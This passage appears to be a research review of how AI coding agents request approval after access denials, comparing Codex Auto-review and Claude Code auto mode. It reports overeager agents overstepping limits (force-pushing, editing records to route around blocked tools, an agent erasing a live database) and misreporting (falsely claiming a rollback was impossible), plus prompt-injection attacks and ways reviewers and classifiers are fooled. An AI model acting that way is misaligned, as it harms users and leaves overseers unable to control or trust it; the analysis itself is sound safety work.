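After an access denial, the alternative to asking a person is to stop, so a larger loss L counts against asking unless the reviewer is good. Two published models of escalation can seem to give the opposite advice because the alternative in both is to go ahead alone. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show that an agent choosing between acting on its own prediction and handing the decision to a person should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the labour cost to the error cost. With a labour cost of $15 and an error cost of $20,000,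 it should escalate unless it is more than 99.9% sure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which models a junior AI model that can hand a task to a senior one, also finds that costlier errors favour escalation.

The choice of baseline matters when an organisation decides whether its review process is worth having. In the example, stopping at the denial loses nothing, the careless reviewer loses an average of $159 per request, and granting every request without review loses $204. The careless reviewer therefore looks like an improvement only when compared with granting every request.

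The figure c also combines the interruption, the time it takes to answer and the delay to the task, which Wang and colleagues treat separately. They find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it works. In the price task, the agent could check the 40 new prices for typing errors while the owner decides. If it finds a permitted route before the owner answers, it can withdraw the request and save the owner time.

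When several agents share one person, Wang and colleagues show that no ranking that scores each request separately is always optimal, because every answer delays the others. Their policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. But their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't capture the risk of a wrong approval.

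That risk may grow with the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate, so d depends on how often the system sends requests. In the worked example, each percentage point of d is worth $4 per request. If one unnecessary request lowered d by a percentage point for the next ten requests, it would cost $40 on top of the $15 interruption.

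### Who should apply the procedure?

The model could in principle make this trade-off itself, but models differ widely in when they choose to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with a hint and the hint's accuracy. They estimated the hint accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Two models had estimates above 100%, so they would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint.

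Telling the models how bad an error was compared with escalating helped when they were also allowed to reason at greater length. When an error was four times as bad as escalating, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on worked examples of calculating when to escalate, made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its score dropped to about 84%.

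An agent that has just received a 403 would have to guess p, L and d, so it seems safer for the organisation to set the rule outside the model and have the agent supply only the facts about the task.

### Other ways to reduce interruptions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules apply first, then allow rules, and a person reviews only the actions that neither set covers. Leaving fewer actions for review reduces interruptions, but every way of doing so has a drawback.

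**Granting narrow access in advance.** The database's owner could permit the agent to change these 40 prices before it starts. Nobody would then have to answer a request during the task, but the owner has to foresee what the task needs and gives up the chance to review the actual changes. Permissions can also remain in place after they are needed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common design in products lets users make an approval persist, for example with an "always allow" button, and each click adds to what the agent may do without asking.

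People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions and passed some to the participant.

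The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the total time, including the time spent setting up the rules, wasn't reliably lower. The group with rules also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

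Even if every overreaching action that did not reach a prompt counts as a refusal, the group with rules approved 54% of overreaching actions, against 40% in the group that decided everything. The difference therefore can't be due only to cautious participants choosing "never" and leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. Yan did not establish the cause. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already been careful.

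The actions in the study had no real consequences, and assignment to groups was not fully random because Yan recruited some participants only for the group with rules. The study also tested broad categories such as "spending", which covers far more than a grant for 40 named records. A narrow grant might be easier to decide on.

Rules for whole categories also depend on sorting each tool into the right category. In a separate test of Yan's classifier, simulated "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

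**Widening the sandbox for routine work.** If harmless actions keep triggering requests, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox boundary instead of teaching Codex's automated reviewer to keep approving them. It suggests adding specific folders that the agent may write to, and allowing precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, but not everything that starts with "python". Codex's reviewer checks only actions that ask to cross the boundary, so the organisation gives up review of whatever it moves inside, including writes to a folder that may later hold something sensitive.

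**Refusing without asking.** Codex can automatically reject some kinds of request and ask the user about others. For example, it can refuse all requests for extra permissions but still ask about commands that need to leave the sandbox. Automatic refusal suits unattended work, where nobody would answer, and prohibitions that no one will lift. However, it loses the value of every good request, which is $141 each time in the worked example with the careful reviewer. With the careless reviewer, automatic refusal is the better choice.

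### What a denial message should contain

A bare 403 leaves every question after the first unanswered. For triage to work, the message should include the reason for the refusal, whether access can be granted, and who can grant it. In the price task, it might read: "Refused: this token can read supplier prices but not change them. The database's owner in finance can grant write access. Purchasing staff may also submit changes through the import queue."

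Existing designs supply parts of this. Sankar and colleagues' checker returns the rules that the call broke and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that returns a reason and a suggestion. When it blocks an email that could leak private data, it tells the agent not to send such data to external addresses, so that the agent tries something else instead of retrying the same email.

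*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) offers a useful model for judging whether access could be granted. It assigns each kind of problem a code with a default of "deny" or "review". The default is "deny" if the server's current policy forbids the action, and "review" if evidence of permission is missing or incomplete, or the tool is high-risk. An agent could use such a code to tell whether asking for access is worthwhile, but "review" doesn't specify who should review the request. Whoever sets the restriction should therefore record its owner at the same time, since neither the agent nor the server can work that out later from the token.

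### Should the agent learn the reason?

Sankar and colleagues tested whether explanations help. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it was also given the rule it had broken and the hint. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. They also raised the number of denied actions that agents later completed properly from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of the distinct actions denied. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

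Explanations therefore seem to prevent a lot of pointless repetition, but most denied actions are still never completed, which is the right outcome for the prohibited ones. The experiment used simulated users and only Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Stronger agents may make better use of explanations, or need them less.

In Guerin and Guerin's system, KAIJU, a model plans the work and separate software checks each call. They deliberately withhold the reason for a block, so a blocked call looks to the model like any other failed call. They argue that an agent that sees why a call was blocked can rephrase it, try other tools and gradually learn the policy's limits, which is especially dangerous if hostile text is steering the agent. They cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to a defence's visible behaviour defeated all twelve defences tested.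 However, KAIJU's experiments measure speed and task completion, not whether withholding reasons reduces probing.

Withholding the reason for a denial also reduces safety. When a call fails, KAIJU has a model plan a replacement, perhaps with different settings or another tool. This is sensible after a fault, but after a deliberate refusal the model looks for another way to get the same result without being told that the call was refused. KAIJU checks each new attempt too, but the restriction holds only if the check recognises every route to the forbidden result.

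How much explaining a denial helps an agent get around the rule depends on how the system enforces it. In Sankar and colleagues' design, an agent may know that the customer must confirm an exchange, but it can't fake the confirmation, which comes from a separate screen that the agent doesn't control. KAIJU rates the risk of general-purpose tools such as shell commands partly by matching patterns in the text, so telling the agent which pattern triggered the block would also tell it what to avoid writing.

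Sankar and colleagues also attacked agents that received explanations, and their checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But they ran no attacks on agents that received bare denials, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations weakened the protection. The agents in those tests also had no permission to change records, so the explanations could reveal little.

The two approaches can be combined because the agent and the reviewer don't need the same message. KAIJU's check can already receive a reason from an outside service, for example that a drone's destination is outside authorised airspace. A workflow could send that reason to the person responsible for the decision and tell the agent only that the refusal is deliberate and that a request is pending. The agent would then know not to treat the refusal as a fault, without learning the policy's limits.

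## Can an automated reviewer decide instead of a person?

Approval requests are a burden largely because they take up a reviewer's time. A model that could judge them well enough would save almost all of that time, and two companies now offer automated review in their coding agents. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, at first as a research preview for Team users, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

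An automated reviewer of this kind can approve only what the user could have approved. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the supplier-price example, Auto-review could let Codex contact the database from outside the sandbox, but the write would still fail with a 403 because the token is read-only, and the database's owner would still have to grant write access.

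### How Auto-review works

Codex normally asks the user before it leaves its sandbox, for example to reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website. When Auto-review is on, the request goes instead to a second Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run. At release, this reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. The action runs if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer refuses, the main agent must find a safer alternative or stop and ask. The user can allow one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

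Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent as the reviewer because developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer has no task to finish, so it should be under less of that pressure.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode checks actions even when an agent has not reached a sandbox boundary. Claude Code first applies fixed rules that allow read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, since the user can inspect those edits later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Auto mode also sets aside any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, because it would let commands skip the classifier.

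The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. An allowed action runs immediately. If the answer is "block", the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally. After a final block, Claude receives a reason and looks for another approach. After several blocks, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

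At launch, the classifier had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, turning off logging and searching for usable credentials. It checks an action against these rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorised. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to an external destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

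### What each reviewer sees

The biggest difference in design is how much of the conversation reaches the reviewer.

| Information | Auto-review | Auto mode's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Relevant ones | Yes, except read-only lookups |
| Agent's messages to the user | Yes | No |
| Tool outputs | Relevant ones | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
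| Other context | Can make read-only checks, but rarely does | Project instructions and the state of uncommitted work |

Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input so that Claude cannot persuade it with a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned". It also removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injection. If a web page tells Claude to send a secret to a stranger, the classifier never reads the page and judges only the attempt to send it. A separate probe scans tool outputs before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they seem hostile.

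Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding Claude's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the users' messages.

The missing context makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude looks up the job's ID. The classifier receives the command to cancel job "abc123" but not the lookup result, so it can't determine whether the ID came from the system or Claude made it up. Similarly, if Claude asks in ordinary prose whether it may delete something and the user answers "yes", the classifier receives the answer without the question.

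Auto-review can check such details against the tool outputs, but it can also be exposed to hostile text in those outputs and to persuasive progress updates from the main agent. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs using the same reviewer model.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

OpenAI reports a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex continued by a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

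Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times in this snapshot, so Auto-review reduced interruptions by a factor of 240. Trębacz and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of roughly 200 and warn that the ratios depend on the work and on how the organisation sets up the sandbox.

The 99% approval rate means the reviewer rarely blocks the agent, but it is little evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Dangerous requests are too rare in OpenAI's real traffic to measure safety, so the company also tested Auto-review on synthetic cases. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding attacks that deleted or tampered with data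 lowered that figure to 90.2%, though the company says that when the reviewer let these attacks through, it was mostly because they weren't serious enough.

If all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of dangerous requests there too, it would have missed about 0.75 dangerous requests per 10,000 actions on average (7 × 0.097 / 0.903). That is low, but real requests may be harder to judge than synthetic ones. The estimate also leaves out the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer did not check.

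### Anthropic's trade-off between blocks and misses

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to the wrong place. The results show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
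| Data transfers missed, synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17. With both stages, the expected number is less than one. But the second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can only remove blocks. Some of the blocks it removes are correct, so the share of missed actions rises.

The 17% figure is the more worrying one, and it rests on few cases. It corresponds to about 9 misses among 52 actions. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, has the limits

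(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, this gives a range of 9% to 30% for the share of overeager actions the classifier might miss.

That range covers only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier could do better or worse on those.

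### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history of a code repository. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

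Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But people rarely spell out every step they would accept, so the classifier has to infer where their consent ends. If the employee in purchasing says "get the supplier prices up to date", they clearly agree to 40 price changes, but probably not to the use of an administrator's tool or a colleague's credential. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

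Its current rules require more explicit approval. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Anthropic has not published a figure for how much these rules reduce misread consent.

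The classifier also blocks actions that the user has prohibited in conversation, for example by saying "don't push". It reads these prohibitions from the transcript at every check, so one can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A permanent deny rule avoids this problem.

*Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, shows how much weight the classifier gives to the user's words. To test the classifier on particular tool calls, the study put instructions to propose them in Claude's system prompt. When the same instructions were moved into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tested. This is mostly reasonable, because the user is the person whose consent matters. But a workflow that forwards emails or support tickets to the agent as user messages would give outsiders the same influence.

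### Tests that Anthropic commissioned or ran

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic in a two-week pilot, described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). The researchers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, used existing benchmarks for monitoring systems, and tried attacks that they adapted as they went.

Apollo gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

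The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, so it may slightly overstate the improvement. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo kept back, the new one would miss about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or 7.8%, which is close enough to 7% to suggest that the improvement was real. The attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so neither figure replaces the 17% for real overeager actions.

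Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

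Sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode, and users had reasons to choose one or the other. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call himself. If other users do the same, manual sessions will contain more work that can cause serious harm, even if people review it well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall in either mode. The gap is still evidence for auto mode, since it held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the classifier.

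In a third comparison, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This doesn't show that auto mode is the better reviewer, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The two products therefore differed mostly in how well their main models resisted the attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised those attacks against an earlier Claude model. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test.

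Willison (2026), a developer who writes about the security of coding agents, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Each rate came from only five runs, and Rehberger does not present them as general success rates.

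### Independent tests of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode soon after its launch. They wrote 128 prompts for infrastructure tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs. Each prompt made the user's purpose clear but left the action's exact target, scope or risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports as 115 of 142.

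Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When agents couldn't use the normal tool for cleaning up old files, they often edited the underlying records directly, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

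Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because their study deliberately used ambiguous requests. People could reasonably disagree about what such requests permit, and BestHub reports that a model first labelled the actions, with human checks. The test also predates Anthropic's later improvements. But vague requests are common, and misreading consent was already the classifier's main weakness in Anthropic's own test.

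The more recent *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks at harm that a command's text doesn't reveal. It gives the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command follows instructions in a project file, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

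The Caper system saves a snapshot of the workspace before running each command in a sandbox without network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then reviews a short report of these effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper reduced this to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the risks included leaked data and weakened security, the replacement reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

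Making the reviewer stricter doesn't solve the problem. When Caper's reviewer saw the full conversation but no report of effects, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell to 17.6%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, harm was 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Wu and colleagues also built Caper, the competitor they were testing. They didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to it, for example by making a tool behave well until it leaves the sandbox.

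Trial runs would help less in the supplier-price example, because Caper can restore local files but can't undo a change in a remote database. If the trial ran with the network off, it would show only that the agent had tried to connect, so the reviewer would still have to judge the update from the request.

Wu and colleagues left Codex out of the comparison because most of the harms in their tasks would happen inside its default sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

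### When is automated review worth using?

The earlier cost formula can also compare automated and human reviewers. In its worked example, where a wrong approval cost $20,000, the average result per request was a gain of $141 with a careful person and a loss of $159 with a careless one.

Suppose an automated reviewer in the same example costs almost nothing, misses 17% of bad requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones. It gains about $127 per request, or between $75 and $159 across the confidence interval for its miss rate. With the error rates Ji and colleagues measured for the classifier on ambiguous requests, it loses about $148. So the same automated reviewer can be nearly as valuable as a careful person or nearly as harmful as a careless one, depending on how clearly the user has stated what they want.

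The better choice also depends on how much a wrong approval would cost. With a miss rate of 17%, the automated reviewer does better than the careful person as long as a wrong approval costs less than about $10,000, because it avoids the $15 cost of interrupting someone. Above that, the person's lower error rate saves more than the interruption costs. If a wrong approval costs $50,000, review by the careful person gains $81 per request, compared with $25 for the automated reviewer.

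This comparison assumes that the person is careful. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. For routine requests, then, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often someone who clicks "approve" without reading. Automated review also sends people fewer requests, which may help them pay attention to the ones they do get. According to Anthropic, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default.

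Both companies still advise against relying on automated review alone. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI found in its own tests that people and other models could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI also says Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

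An automated reviewer can also fail for many users at once. Vaughan (2026), a developer who writes about Codex, reports that a July 2026 update to Auto-review's instructions made the reviewer treat ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft and routine credential replacement as credential harvesting. He says OpenAI withdrew the change. A human reviewer can misjudge requests just as badly, but those mistakes don't spread to every other team at once.

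The users Anthropic interviewed mostly combine automated and human review. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks each comment Claude writes on a colleague's pull request. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Auto mode and Codex both support this combination to some extent. In auto mode, users can set "ask" rules that force a prompt for chosen actions, and Codex still asks the user before it controls another application on the computer.

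In the supplier-price workflow, an automated reviewer could decide on routine requests, such as one to install a library the agent needs to check the price file. The database's owner would still decide whether the agent may change prices.

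## What should an approval request show, and how carefully do people read it?

An approval request adds protection only if the person who receives it would notice a bad one. To test whether people notice, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

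Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many approval requests, most of them harmless. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Reviewers who each get only a few requests could therefore still approve most of the dangerous ones.

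A person would also have added little as a second check. Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands, 116 in all, would have got past the classifier. The testers refused only 6 of these, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands. At their overall refusal rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. They probably recognised mainly the commands that were also easy for the classifier to detect.

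### How much does the study show?

Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published these results to explain why that alternative was becoming the default. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose by approving, and people protecting their own data might well read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position wasn't random, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in more than tiredness.

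Anthropic's usage data is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% in the snapshot described earlier, so a high approval rate can occur without boredom.

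Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read some dialogs, but they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. Their efforts to avoid prompts are a clearer sign that prompts are a burden. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

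### Independent studies of people supervising agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the requests had started to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

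These are people's own descriptions of their habits, which may be too flattering. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a lab study in which 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing how their first solutions had done, in 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

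In Yan's simulated day too, participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they blocked overreach. The group with rules blocked less of it than the group that decided on every action, yet both reported a strong sense of control. A workflow's designers therefore can't rely on reviewers' own reports to judge whether review works.

Dissanayake and colleagues trace this problem back to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which a person supervising a machine that has taken over routine work loses the experience they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, and that they may defer to its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Both can happen when an agent's requests are nearly always fine.

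### Does a fuller request help?

Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A command can reveal very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study, and in 31 reports the prompt had shown commands instead of their effects on files.

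*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information helps. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. Hostile text in a vendor's note then leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

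The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
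| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Each screen had only 20 participants, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The organised screen also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest screens.

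Even with the short description, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, a higher rate than in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that half of the requests here were unsafe, which gave participants a reason to keep looking for problems, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. Real requests are more like those in Anthropic's study in this respect, so the rates in the table are probably too optimistic for everyday use.

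The differences could still determine whether requesting approval is worthwhile. If reviewers performed as they did in the table, then using the figures from the earlier worked example, each request would lose about $55 on average with the short description and gain about $56 with the organised screen. The $56 gain accounts for good requests that reviewers wrongly refuse.

### What the request should contain

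Hossain and colleagues tested showing reviewers the exact action, the user's instructions and the history. There are practical reasons to include the other items below, but these studies did not test how those items affect reviewers' decisions.

| Item | Why the reviewer needs it | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and target | To approve one thing and not a general goal | The call that the system recorded |
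| The refusal | To see which restriction they would be lifting | The service's response |
| Why the task needs the access | To judge whether the request fits the task | The user's own words, then the agent's explanation |
| What will change | To judge effects that the command may hide | A comparison of old and new values |
| Whether anyone can undo it | To decide how cautious to be | The resource's owner, or a backup that someone has tested |
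| Narrower options | To help without granting everything | The agent's suggestions |
| Expiry | To keep access from outlasting the task | A limit set by the owner |

Showing the refusal may also make people read more carefully. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily noticed faulty code when a check had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and come from a different kind of review. Still, an access denial is also a failure that the reviewer could see, and a vague request for "permission to continue" hides it.

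Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it. Their participants considered reversibility alongside the type of action, and several were especially cautious about deletion. An interface could then save its strongest warnings for irreversible actions.

An expiry matters because people forget what they have granted, and some products make access hard to revoke. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner found no way within Anthropic's Claude Cowork app to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. Older sessions kept that access when users reopened them. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues that a five-minute permission for one defined action is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. The sample approval in UT Austin's course slides, *Authorization you build*, expires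 after 15 minutes. The clock should start when the owner approves, because otherwise a request that waits two hours will have expired before anyone reads it.

An approval request can show too much detail. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The request should fit the main facts on one screen and link to the full log.

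### Separating facts from the agent's account

An agent can be wrong about what it has done, and hostile text may have influenced what it writes. UT Austin's slides describe an incident in July 2025 in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze. The agent then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. If an agent made the opposite error in an approval request and wrongly claimed that a deletion was reversible, a reviewer could approve it and lose the data.

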